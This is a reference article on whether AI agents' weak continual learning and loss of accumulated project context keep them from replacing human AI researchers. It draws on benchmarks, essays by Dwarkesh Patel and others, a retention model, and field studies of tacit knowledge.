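# Continual learning and accumulated project context as a barrier to automated AI research

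## What project context is and where an AI agent can keep it

Project context is what someone has learned by working on a project: the facts, the decisions and their reasons, the attempts that failed, and a sense of what is likely to work. Some of it is in files that anyone can open. The rest is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not written down or cannot fully write down. Human researchers build up project context over months. An AI agent (a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal) usually starts each task as the same trained model, with whatever notes someone has left for it. Some people argue that this difference will keep agents from replacing researchers.

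Suppose a researcher has spent six months testing whether the order of a small language model's training text affects how well it answers science questions. A colleague then opens an AI agent in the researcher's repository, the folder that holds the project's code and the history of changes to it.

| What the researcher knows | Written down? | What the agent can find |
|---|---|---|
| Which script trains the model, and with what settings | Yes, in the code | All of it |
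| The test questions changed in March, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones | Partly: the history shows the new file, but no note about the old scores | The change, if it looks; the consequence only by inference |
| Each training batch holds 256 examples because larger batches crashed machines that the lab has since replaced | The number, but not the reason | The number |
| Eleven orderings of the text gave poor results | Four have logs; she deleted the other seven | Four failures |
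| A half-point gap between two runs usually vanishes when she repeats them with a new random seed | No | Nothing yet |
| One of the three remaining ideas is probably a dead end | No | Nothing |

The agent could fill some of the gaps in the last column more easily than others. It could measure the noise by repeating a few runs, using some computing time. It could also try a larger batch, and would find that the old limit no longer applies. But it may well spend days on one of the seven orderings that left no record. The researcher might struggle to explain her hunch about the probable dead end, even to a colleague who asked.

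### What agents can do in late 2026

The agent in this example can do much more than the coding assistants of 2024, which completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's coding agent, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and checking the result. To fix failing tests, the agent runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It can take dozens of such steps without human intervention. It can run any command its user could type, including commands that launch experiments in a machine-learning project. It can also give parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and send back summaries.

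The jobs have grown longer too. A slide from an Anthropic talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows that the length of task Claude models can handle, measured in human working time, rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

Strings of related assignments remain harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by a group of more than 50 domain experts, has 120 tasks from professional work, each made up of five assignments in which later ones draw on earlier ones. The designers built the tasks around five kinds of reusable knowledge: tools and skills, data from earlier assignments, strategy, the user's preferences, and the rules of the profession. The researcher's failed orderings would count as strategy, which covers recurring pitfalls. The best of 17 configurations, Claude Code running Claude Opus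 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Task difficulty also lowers these scores, so they don't measure learning alone. Each assignment has about 27 grading criteria on average, and an agent that fails an assignment never sees the later ones in that task.

### From the model's weights to the notes on disk

An agent is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they normally stay fixed during use. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts them so that the model predicts the next word across a huge body of text. If the agent in the example runs on the same model version as an agent that opened the repository six months ago, the two have identical weights, regardless of what happened in the project in between.

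Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on additional data, which changes its weights. A laboratory could in principle fine-tune a model on its own project records, but not every model is available for fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the company's API for Claude did not offer it as of October 2026.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says a token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude.

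The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the material the model saw in training. Current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. While information is in the window, a model can adapt to it with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

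The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the files and manages what enters the context window. For example, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which anything not saved is lost. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session to disk, and a user can reopen it to continue that session, but a new session begins with an empty conversation.

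A memory store is designed to outlast a session. It holds notes, logs or files that later sessions can read. Claude Code has two kinds. People write the first, a project file called CLAUDE.md, which contains information such as build commands and conventions. Anthropic advises adding to it when the agent makes the same mistake twice or when a new teammate would need the same explanation. The model writes the second, which consists of notes on the user's preferences and corrections, where to find outside information, and decisions that nobody could work out from the code or its history. The reason for the batch size of 256 would qualify, provided that somebody mentioned it during a session. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever limit comes first, load automatically into a new session. That is around 7,000 tokens, or less than one percent of a million-token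 window. The agent has to open the more detailed files when it needs them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that carries project conventions and known pitfalls into new conversations, though OpenAI's *Memories* described it in May 2026 as off by default.

When a session outgrows its context window, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that after compaction an agent can silently undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

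### Continual learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, gained efficiently and without losing earlier abilities. The researcher meets all three conditions without trying. What she learned about the test questions in March still affects how she interprets a score in August. She needed only a few repeated runs to learn how noisy the test is, and learning this did not make her worse at writing code. Whether an agent's experience has a lasting effect is nearly a yes-or-no question, while efficiency and retention are matters of degree, so an agent that keeps a file of useful notes is already a continual learner, though perhaps a weak one. How long the learning must last depends on the job. If a context window could hold a whole six-month project, learning within it would last long enough to matter, even if the harness erased everything at the end.

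Continual learning used to have a narrower meaning. In 1989 researchers found that training a neural network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, was the field's main concern for decades. In the classical formulation, tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data. At step k the learner trains on task k with little or no access to the earlier data, and the aim is to keep the total expected error over all k tasks low. Hou and colleagues point out that this work assumed that learning happens before the system is used, that the weights hold the result, and that gradient-based training (many small corrections to the weights, each in the direction that reduces error) produces it. Language-model agents relaxed all three assumptions, as researchers from 2023 on built agents that kept lessons from feedback, or reusable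 pieces of code, outside the model and applied them to later tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam* gives a general form that covers the old meaning and the new one:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the stored state, which is everything the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes and skills. The new experience, e, includes the agent's actions, its tools' outputs, and any feedback. The update rule U takes all three and returns new weights and a new stored state. If the weights stay frozen, as they do in most agents now on sale, then U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and anything the agent learns must be stored in s′.

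### Three routes by which experience can persist

At each step, a model's output ordinarily depends on its weights and on the text in its context window, which the harness assembles from the stored state and the current task. Past experience can therefore affect the agent's next action through either the weights or the window. It can enter the window in two different ways, so there are three routes in all. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a coarser division, grouping methods by whether they update the weights.

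**Longer context.** The simplest update rule appends the new experience to the old record, so that s′ is s followed by e, and the harness puts the entire record into the window. Nobody has to decide in advance what will matter, and the exact wording of every error message survives, but the model has to process the whole record as it works. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends long-lived conversations for important projects, so that old decisions and open questions can accumulate there, and warns that they may cost more to run than a fresh, short one. Hou and colleagues distinguish two limits on the record's usefulness. The window has a fixed length, and the model attends unevenly to what the window holds, so doubling the text does not double the usable information. Once the harness starts compacting the record, something has to choose what to keep, and the system is in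 effect using the next route.

**Better stored state.** Here the update rule selects and rewrites experience. The agent or a person turns it into notes, instructions or reusable code, and the harness later loads the parts that seem relevant. The store can grow far beyond the context window, and people can read it, correct it and delete single entries. But a lesson is no help if nobody records it or if the agent doesn't find the record. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls it functional forgetting when a record is still in the store but ranks too low in a search to be retrieved. Stale and contradictory entries also pile up as the store grows, and retrieving the wrong one can do harm.

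**Changed weights.** The third route returns a new θ, through fine-tuning or a related method. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the window, needs no search, and may carry over to situations unlike the one that taught it. This is perhaps the closest counterpart to the researcher's feel for a noisy result, which she also uses without looking it up. However, changing the weights takes a lot of compute and is hard to control. Training spreads a lesson across millions of numbers, so engineers cannot easily find it, tell when it was learned, or remove it. Repeated training can also reinforce the agent's own mistakes or cause catastrophic forgetting. Many methods therefore train only a small set of added weights and leave the original model unchanged, which reduces forgetting but creates new problems, such as sending a question to the wrong module.

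According to Hou and colleagues, information takes less work to write and is easier to inspect as one moves from weights to stored notes to the context window, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks. They conclude that the layers serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives stored notes a larger role and holds that a well-managed memory can support continual learning without changes to the base model. It also lists internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while reading, as another place to keep experience. A harness can save and reload these, so they belong to s in the formula, but people cannot read them and they work only with the model that produced them.

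A lesson can also move from one storage place to another. Hou and colleagues describe a method called SKILL0, in which an agent first collects reusable skills in an external library, and further training then puts selected skills into the weights.

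## The argument that agents cannot replace researchers until they learn on the job

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, published a widely read version of the argument, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later described as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show, which tidied automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post, and drafted essays with him passage by passage. The tasks were short, self-contained and entirely text-based, but he rated the models five out of ten at them and still paid a person to do the transcripts.

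Patel's main complaint was that the models did not improve with practice. When he drafted an essay with one, its suggestions for roughly the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and told the model what was wrong, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, such as what his audience responded to. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence.

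Patel compared the models' situation to learning the saxophone from written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next, who has never played and must perform Charlie Parker from them. He thinks no child would learn this way, however good the notes became. More careful notes would help with what the teacher forgot to write down, but not with what text cannot convey.

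AI research is probably easier to put into words than saxophone playing, since much of it consists of code, logs and numbers. Patel expected written summaries to be most brittle outside software engineering. But even in programming, he had often seen Claude Code undo a hard-won optimization after compaction, the same failure Hou and colleagues describe.

### Training skills in beforehand

Before anyone uses a model, an AI company can also try to teach it what it will need. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Models practise using a web browser, for example, or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this poses a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon. The training is pointless if models will soon learn on the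 job, because an agent could then pick up Excel when it needed to, but if models won't soon learn this way, AGI is not close.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company whose models could learn Excel on the job might still prefer to teach it once and spare millions of users the trouble. Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. His better example is a skill that hardly anyone else needs. A biologist told him that she spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that they would need one training pipeline for the way this lab prepares its slides, another for the lab's next small task, and so on, whereas a person needs none of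 them. Knowing about the half-point of noise described in the previous section is local knowledge of the same kind.

Patel also considered the objection that companies may only need to train one excellent automated researcher, whose millions of copies could then work out how to make models learn from experience. He found this "super implausible" because the researcher would lack a basic learning ability that children have. By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he treated the question as open and left it for a future essay. The later position seems right. People can build things that do what they cannot, such as aircraft, so his earlier argument works only if the research itself requires learning on the job.

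### Why research might require it

A 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, which includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that agents cannot replace AI researchers until they learn on the job. Human researchers spend years reading and writing proposals, code, critiques and papers. They learn from their own and other people's successes and failures, and they draw general lessons that improve the next project. One failed experiment can teach a researcher that the test was too noisy, that her prediction was overconfident, and that a check using fewer resources would have settled the matter. An agent can keep a research log and review its predictions if told to, but getting it to reliably pick out and absorb the important lesson remains an unsolved problem.

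The sequence also notes that agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any individual person does, yet they had not become as good at carrying research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice. Perhaps, then, agents lack a good way to learn from experience. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) likewise reports an increasing sense that this is one of the areas where the gap between humans and AI is largest.

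However, agents might fall short for other reasons, such as poor planning, which better training before release could fix. The sequence itself allows that major advances in AI may need no breakthrough in continual learning. It is also mostly about research skill, while Patel's examples are mostly about knowledge of one workplace. Research skill, such as the ability to design a clean experiment, is useful in every project, so a company can train it into its next model and every copy will have it. But no general training run will include a fact that is useful in only one project, such as that the test questions changed in March.

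### The argument in steps

Applied to research projects, the argument has four premises:

1. *Project context accounts for much of what a researcher contributes.* This predicts that researchers become markedly more productive over their first months on a project, and that the project suffers when they leave. If capable newcomers with access to the files caught up within days, the premise would be in trouble.
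2. *Nobody can supply most of that context in advance, through training or documents.* Newcomers who still struggle with well-documented projects would be evidence for this. Agents that work as well from a written handover as the person who wrote it would be evidence against.
3. *Agents keep too little of what they learn while working on the project.* To test this, one can compare agents that keep their experience with agents that start afresh, using something like the gain measure in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which separates learning from prior ability. Small gains over long strings of related tasks would support the premise, and gains as large as people make from the same experience would refute it.
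4. *Neither greater ability nor larger numbers of agents can make up for the loss.* The most telling evidence against this would be agents that complete months-long projects to a researcher's standard in spite of frequent resets. It would count in favor if stronger models kept failing in the same way, by repeating dead ends or reversing decisions whose reasons they had lost.

*Conclusion: agents cannot replace researchers until they learn on the job much better than they do now, even if they write nearly all the code.*

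The conclusion is only about replacement. An agent that relies on a person for project context might still multiply that person's output, and a laboratory might then need fewer people for each project. The premises are also matters of degree. "Too little" in the third premise could mean that an agent forgets anywhere from one percent to half of what it learns each day.

### A model of what survives each handover

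Small losses can matter a great deal over a long project. The following model is this reference's own illustration. Suppose that each session yields k useful lessons, and that a share r of everything the agent knows about the project survives each handover to the next session. After one session the stock of lessons is k. After two it is k + rk, after three it is k + rk + r²k, and after N sessions the series adds up to

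k(1 − r^N)/(1 − r)

or simply kN if nothing gets lost. One session per working day for six months makes N about 125. The table gives the stock in units of one session's lessons.

| Share surviving each handover | After 25 sessions | After 125 sessions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 22.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| 100% | 25 | 125 | None |

An agent that keeps 90% of its lessons at each handover has 9.5 sessions' worth by the 29th session and hardly improves after that. Its total levels off when each handover loses one session's worth of lessons, which is as much as each session adds. An agent that loses only 1% at each handover still has more than half of what a perfect learner would have after six months. Someone who watched a single handover might not notice the difference between these two agents.

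The formula assumes that every lesson is equally likely to be lost at every handover. This fits a summary that the harness repeatedly re-summarizes, but not a code comment, which may last for years. Suppose that 80% of lessons go into permanent files and the rest disappear at the next handover. After 125 sessions, the agent has about 100 sessions' worth of lessons. If instead every lesson had an 80% chance of surviving each handover, the stock would level off at 5 sessions' worth. The first handover loses a fifth of the lessons in both cases, so a test of one handover would give the same result for both.

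The model leaves out several things that could change its results. Lessons differ in value, and one note about the changed test questions may matter more than a dozen notes about formatting. Some lessons become outdated, as the limit on batch size did when the lab replaced its machines, so forgetting can help. Many copies of an agent can also learn at once. If 13 copies learned entirely different things each day and pooled them, their shared stock of lessons would level off at 130 sessions' worth with 90% retention, slightly above what one perfect learner gathers in six months. Copies working on the same project would learn many of the same things, so the advantage would be smaller.

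### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that nobody had yet solved continual learning. But he thought much of Patel's trouble was a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have got more out of his tools. Patel could load a curated set of similar exercises at the start of each session to help a model with his style. He could protect an optimization by writing a comment in the code explaining why it is there, as programmers do. Mowshowitz thought the comment should work but didn't know whether it would yet. In terms of the model above, it would keep the lesson in a lasting file instead of a summary that keeps changing.

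Mowshowitz was also unconvinced by the saxophone analogy, because a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes or more and look up far more. It can write its own tools and hand parts of the job to other copies. The teacher can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as necessary, which is impossible with children. Human learning is also expensive. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and American doctors need four years of medical school and then a residency that requires subsidies. Few companies have spent anything like that on teaching an AI system one job, and he expected the results to improve once they did.

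These suggestions work best for lessons that somebody has already noticed and can explain. An engineer who knows why an optimization matters can write the comment, but a researcher who has a hunch about a dead end and can't explain it can't record it for the agent. If a person has to decide what the agent should remember, the agent has not fully replaced that person.

Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who disputed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally unlike human learning. Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought AI systems could do the same, though they were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples. He regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks, since agents in 2025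 couldn't match human programmers given three hours. That evidence is out of date, as Claude Opus 4.6 has since managed tasks that take people 12 hours. If agents keep overcoming their other weaknesses, missing project context may well explain a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Whether in-context learning is enough

Another view is that agents can already learn on the job, because they learn from whatever is in the context window. A reader's comment on Patel's December essay suggested that training in diverse enough environments might produce agents that can figure out new situations as they go, writing notes to themselves in files. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context plus memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes.

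In June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel himself raised the possibility that a long context window could be enough. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive, and those six months might fit in the window. He had several doubts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told him that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they handle long ones. Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically extend to long ones. Long contexts also take up a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, he calculated that each token in the window adds 320 kilobytes of stored intermediate numbers. At that rate, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes. Training leaves only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token, some 35 million times less.

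Patel thought that new ways of compressing this record could ease the memory problem. His deeper objection was that whatever an agent learns in its context window is wasted unless it gets into the weights, where every copy can use it. But changing the weights takes far more data than one user's sessions provide. Cursor's code-completion model does learn from its users, but it learns the same thing from all of them, using more than 400 million requests a day. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it had to rely on Markdown text files to carry information from one session to the next.

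His point about waste matters less for a single research project than for his larger hope that one model will learn every job in the economy. To replace the researcher in the example, an agent has to remember her project until it ends, but it would not need to teach anything to the copies working elsewhere. The limits on long contexts and on notes are therefore more serious objections here than the absence of weight updates.

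### Whether a more capable agent needs less memory

A sufficiently capable agent might not have to remember much. It can read in minutes a codebase that a new employee would study for months, guess why someone chose an odd setting, and check the guess. If it forgets a lesson, it loses only the time it takes to learn it again.

Some lessons take much longer to relearn than others. An agent could learn how noisy the researcher's test is from a few repeated runs. But if a lesson came from a month of training on a large cluster, relearning it could take another month, unless the agent found a quicker test or could work out the answer from theory. Agents also have to suspect that something is missing before they look for it. An agent that doesn't know that the test questions changed in March may compare old scores with new ones and see nothing wrong. Researchers can measure how often rediscovery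 works by resetting agents between related tasks.

Patel also argues that models have improved fastest in fields such as coding, where thousands of copies can attempt the same problem from the same starting point during training. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case, and the result may take months to arrive. AI research seems to fall in between, since a laboratory can repeat small experiments thousands of times but can afford only a few of the largest training runs.

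Large numbers of agents could still learn quickly as a group. In a comment on Patel's December essay, the same reader imagines a company of agents that notices it lacks a skill, does the work of thousands of engineers to build practice environments for it, and trains its models on them. Even if this took a thousand times as much data as a person needs, tens of thousands of copies could gather it faster than a person learns the job. The reader makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send each copy into a different war to practice.

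Nathan Lambert went further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current trajectory of AI progress. In the replies that Mowshowitz collected, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning from few examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, thought that superhuman coding agents would speed up research enough to produce flexible on-the-job learning soon afterwards. If they are right, automated research could lead to continual learning instead of requiring it first.

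## Field studies of tacit knowledge in laboratories and programming teams

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, held that people know more than they can tell. In one of his examples, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, but few could explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi thought science also depends on such tacit knowledge. If he was right, even careful documentation may never supply all of a researcher's project context. Sociologists have since tested the idea by watching scientists try to repeat each other's work.

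### Building a laser from published papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, which he found by asking each laboratory for the names of others. He later interviewed members of the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Collins learned of the connection to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge from a referee, after he had written the paper.

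None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. People twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

The documents left out details such as where to put a large capacitor. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that a scientist with only a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench, which would make the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. In another case, the written information made the job harder. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape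 of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group found impossible. Two other groups built working lasers without it, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape from templates and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the failures occurred simply because competing laboratories withheld information. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. The early papers were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Collins also warned that the laser probably suited his argument unusually well. The technique was new, so scientists had not learned the necessary skills during their training, and much of the skill was visible in the equipment.

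### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Secrecy is a less likely explanation in Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), because the scientists worked side by side. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly it loses energy when it vibrates. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

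To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a crystal from a thread in a vacuum, makes it vibrate and times how quickly the vibration dies away. Friction at the thread or its clamp gives a falsely low result. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not get a high value on either visit. They succeeded in June 1999, after the Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow for another week. A member of the Glasgow group who had watched him work then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

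A published description mentioned that a film of fat where the thread touched the crystal was important, but there was no good way to specify the right amount. The Moscow physicist sometimes greased the silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also used a shorter thread than the Glasgow group and a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which let him make more attempts. The leader of the Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value that held steady for a morning, whereas the Moscow physicist would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

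Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that visits can pass on. People may conceal a trick, or fail to mention it because they don't realize the other person needs it. They have to show some things, such as how much grease is enough. Some habits matter though nobody has noticed that they do, and people have some abilities, such as speaking grammatically, without knowing how they do it. He found no sign that the last kind had passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, since they already shared the general language of science. Much of the rest could have gone into a document once somebody noticed it mattered. As a partial remedy, Collins suggested that papers report how hard a result was to get, for instance that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs.

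### Copying a nuclear weapon

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of nuclear weapons design, a field in which governments had far more money to spend and much better documents. The study, a version of which appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of the first American bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and the record of other countries' programs. Some of the physicists who set up the Los Alamos laboratory expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan allowed for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were solving practical engineering problems.

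By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these did not replace judgment. One said a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook.

The Soviet atomic bomb program came close to testing whether written instructions were enough to build a bomb. A spy had supplied a detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviet team still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years to copy the design, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

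However, both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and Britain had fewer resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that differences like these rule out any estimate of how long the design alone takes. They also note the designers may have had a motive to stress their own judgment, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who supported a ban did not deny that judgment mattered.

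### Naur's theory of a program

Programmers, unlike physicists, build something that is itself a text, but Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that this text is secondary. He held that the main product of programming is the understanding that the programmers develop, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the real activity it supports, justify why the part is the way it is, and see how best to change it when needs change.

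His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second team wanted to adapt the original team's compiler for a slightly larger language and a different computer. It had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and the original team's advice. In several major cases, the second team proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, and overlooked features that the documents discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless.

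Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep running it, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". His two cases, which he knew at first hand or from people who did, don't support so strong a claim. Also, a team that overlooks something in the documents may only need to read them more carefully, which an agent with a long context window might do better than a person.

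He also argued more generally that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can for faces. In 1985 that was a good reason to doubt that a computer could ever do it. But neural networks have since learned to recognize faces without anyone writing down the rules, so the argument doesn't show that a language model cannot form a theory of a program.

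Some evidence suggests that models form at least part of what Naur called a theory of the program. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple statistical tests on a model's internal activations can recover properties of the program it is editing, and even of later versions it has not yet written. This is much less than Naur meant by a theory, which includes the reasons for the design. It also normally disappears when the session ends, so each new session is, in Naur's terms, like handing the program to a new team.

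*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's position more directly. It argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in code, which others can run and check. But code can work without recording the reasons behind it, such as the reason for the batch size of 256 in the earlier example.

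The case studies are good evidence that skilled groups have important knowledge missing from their documents, and that it spreads when people work together or when someone experienced reviews a newcomer's plans. They are poor evidence of how much difference this knowledge makes, because Collins picked techniques that were hard to copy and none of the studies compares similar teams with and without experienced people. Measuring that takes other methods, such as statistics on what happens when experienced people leave, or trials comparing programmers who know a codebase with programmers who don't.

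### Which kinds machine-learning research depends on

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, either because they want to keep it secret or because they never thought to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by living in the group, as a cyclist learns how to behave in a particular city's traffic.

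| Kind | Example in machine learning | How an agent might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Why the batch size is 256 | By asking, reading old messages or running a test |
| Somatic | Typing quickly | It has no need to |
| Collective | Which comparisons other researchers consider fair | From the field's writing, or by working with a group |

Machine-learning research needs very little somatic knowledge, so most of what matters is relational or collective. Better notes can capture relational knowledge but may not capture collective knowledge. The position of the capacitor looks relational, since anyone who knew about it could have written it down. But according to Taber's (2013) review of the book, the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to pass on without exchanging staff is collective. If a lab's feel for which results to trust is also collective, an agent may have to take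 part in the lab's work to learn it.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to agents that write code to reproduce machine-learning papers. A missing detail is relational if the agent can work it out from the papers that the target paper cites and their code. It is somatic, in a looser sense than Collins's, if the agent also has to run its own code and look at the results. It is collective if the agent needs experience of many similar projects. The paper's system searched for all three kinds, and on 40 papers its code came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average. That is encouraging, but these definitions only cover knowledge that an agent can recover from such sources. They exclude the reason for a choice if nobody recorded it and no experiment would reveal it.

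### How far the findings carry over to AI research

Machine-learning papers also leave out tricks and settings, though they seem easier to work from than the laser papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. It also tested four AI agents on reproducing one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code.

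So the code probably contains important information that the papers lack, although the three groups contain different papers. But agents also failed on most papers that came with everything. In 63 of the 400 runs, they wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the computing budget. Perhaps these agents lacked the patience that the Glasgow group learned from its visitor more than they lacked facts about the paper. Better general training could teach that patience. Stronger models than these four were already available, so the best agents would probably do better.

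*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found that in 11 of 13 astronomy studies published in *Nature*, at least one ambiguity prevented agents from identifying a single correct way to repeat the analysis. The agents could find facts and carry out well-defined calculations, but they often failed to notice that a detail in one part of a paper affected a later step. Access to the data and code did not reliably solve the problem.

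AI research can leave far better records than a laser bench. A computer can log every run, message and edit, including those that nobody considers important at the time. The Glasgow physicists recorded whose skin had greased each thread only because they had realized it mattered. Logs can also provide the figures that Collins wanted in papers, such as how many attempts failed before the first success. But they preserve what people did better than why they did it. Full logs from the earlier example would keep an agent from repeating the failed orderings, but they would not convey the researcher's hunch.

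Models have read far more papers, code and technical discussion than any apprentice could, which should give them much of the field's collective knowledge. They will know less about failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and about the private habits of individual labs. To learn about these, an agent would need something closer to an apprenticeship. If it worked on a project from the first day, it could see nearly everything that happened on the computers and ask about the rest, but it would have to remember what it learned from one session to the next.

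## Statistical studies of tenure, experience and team knowledge

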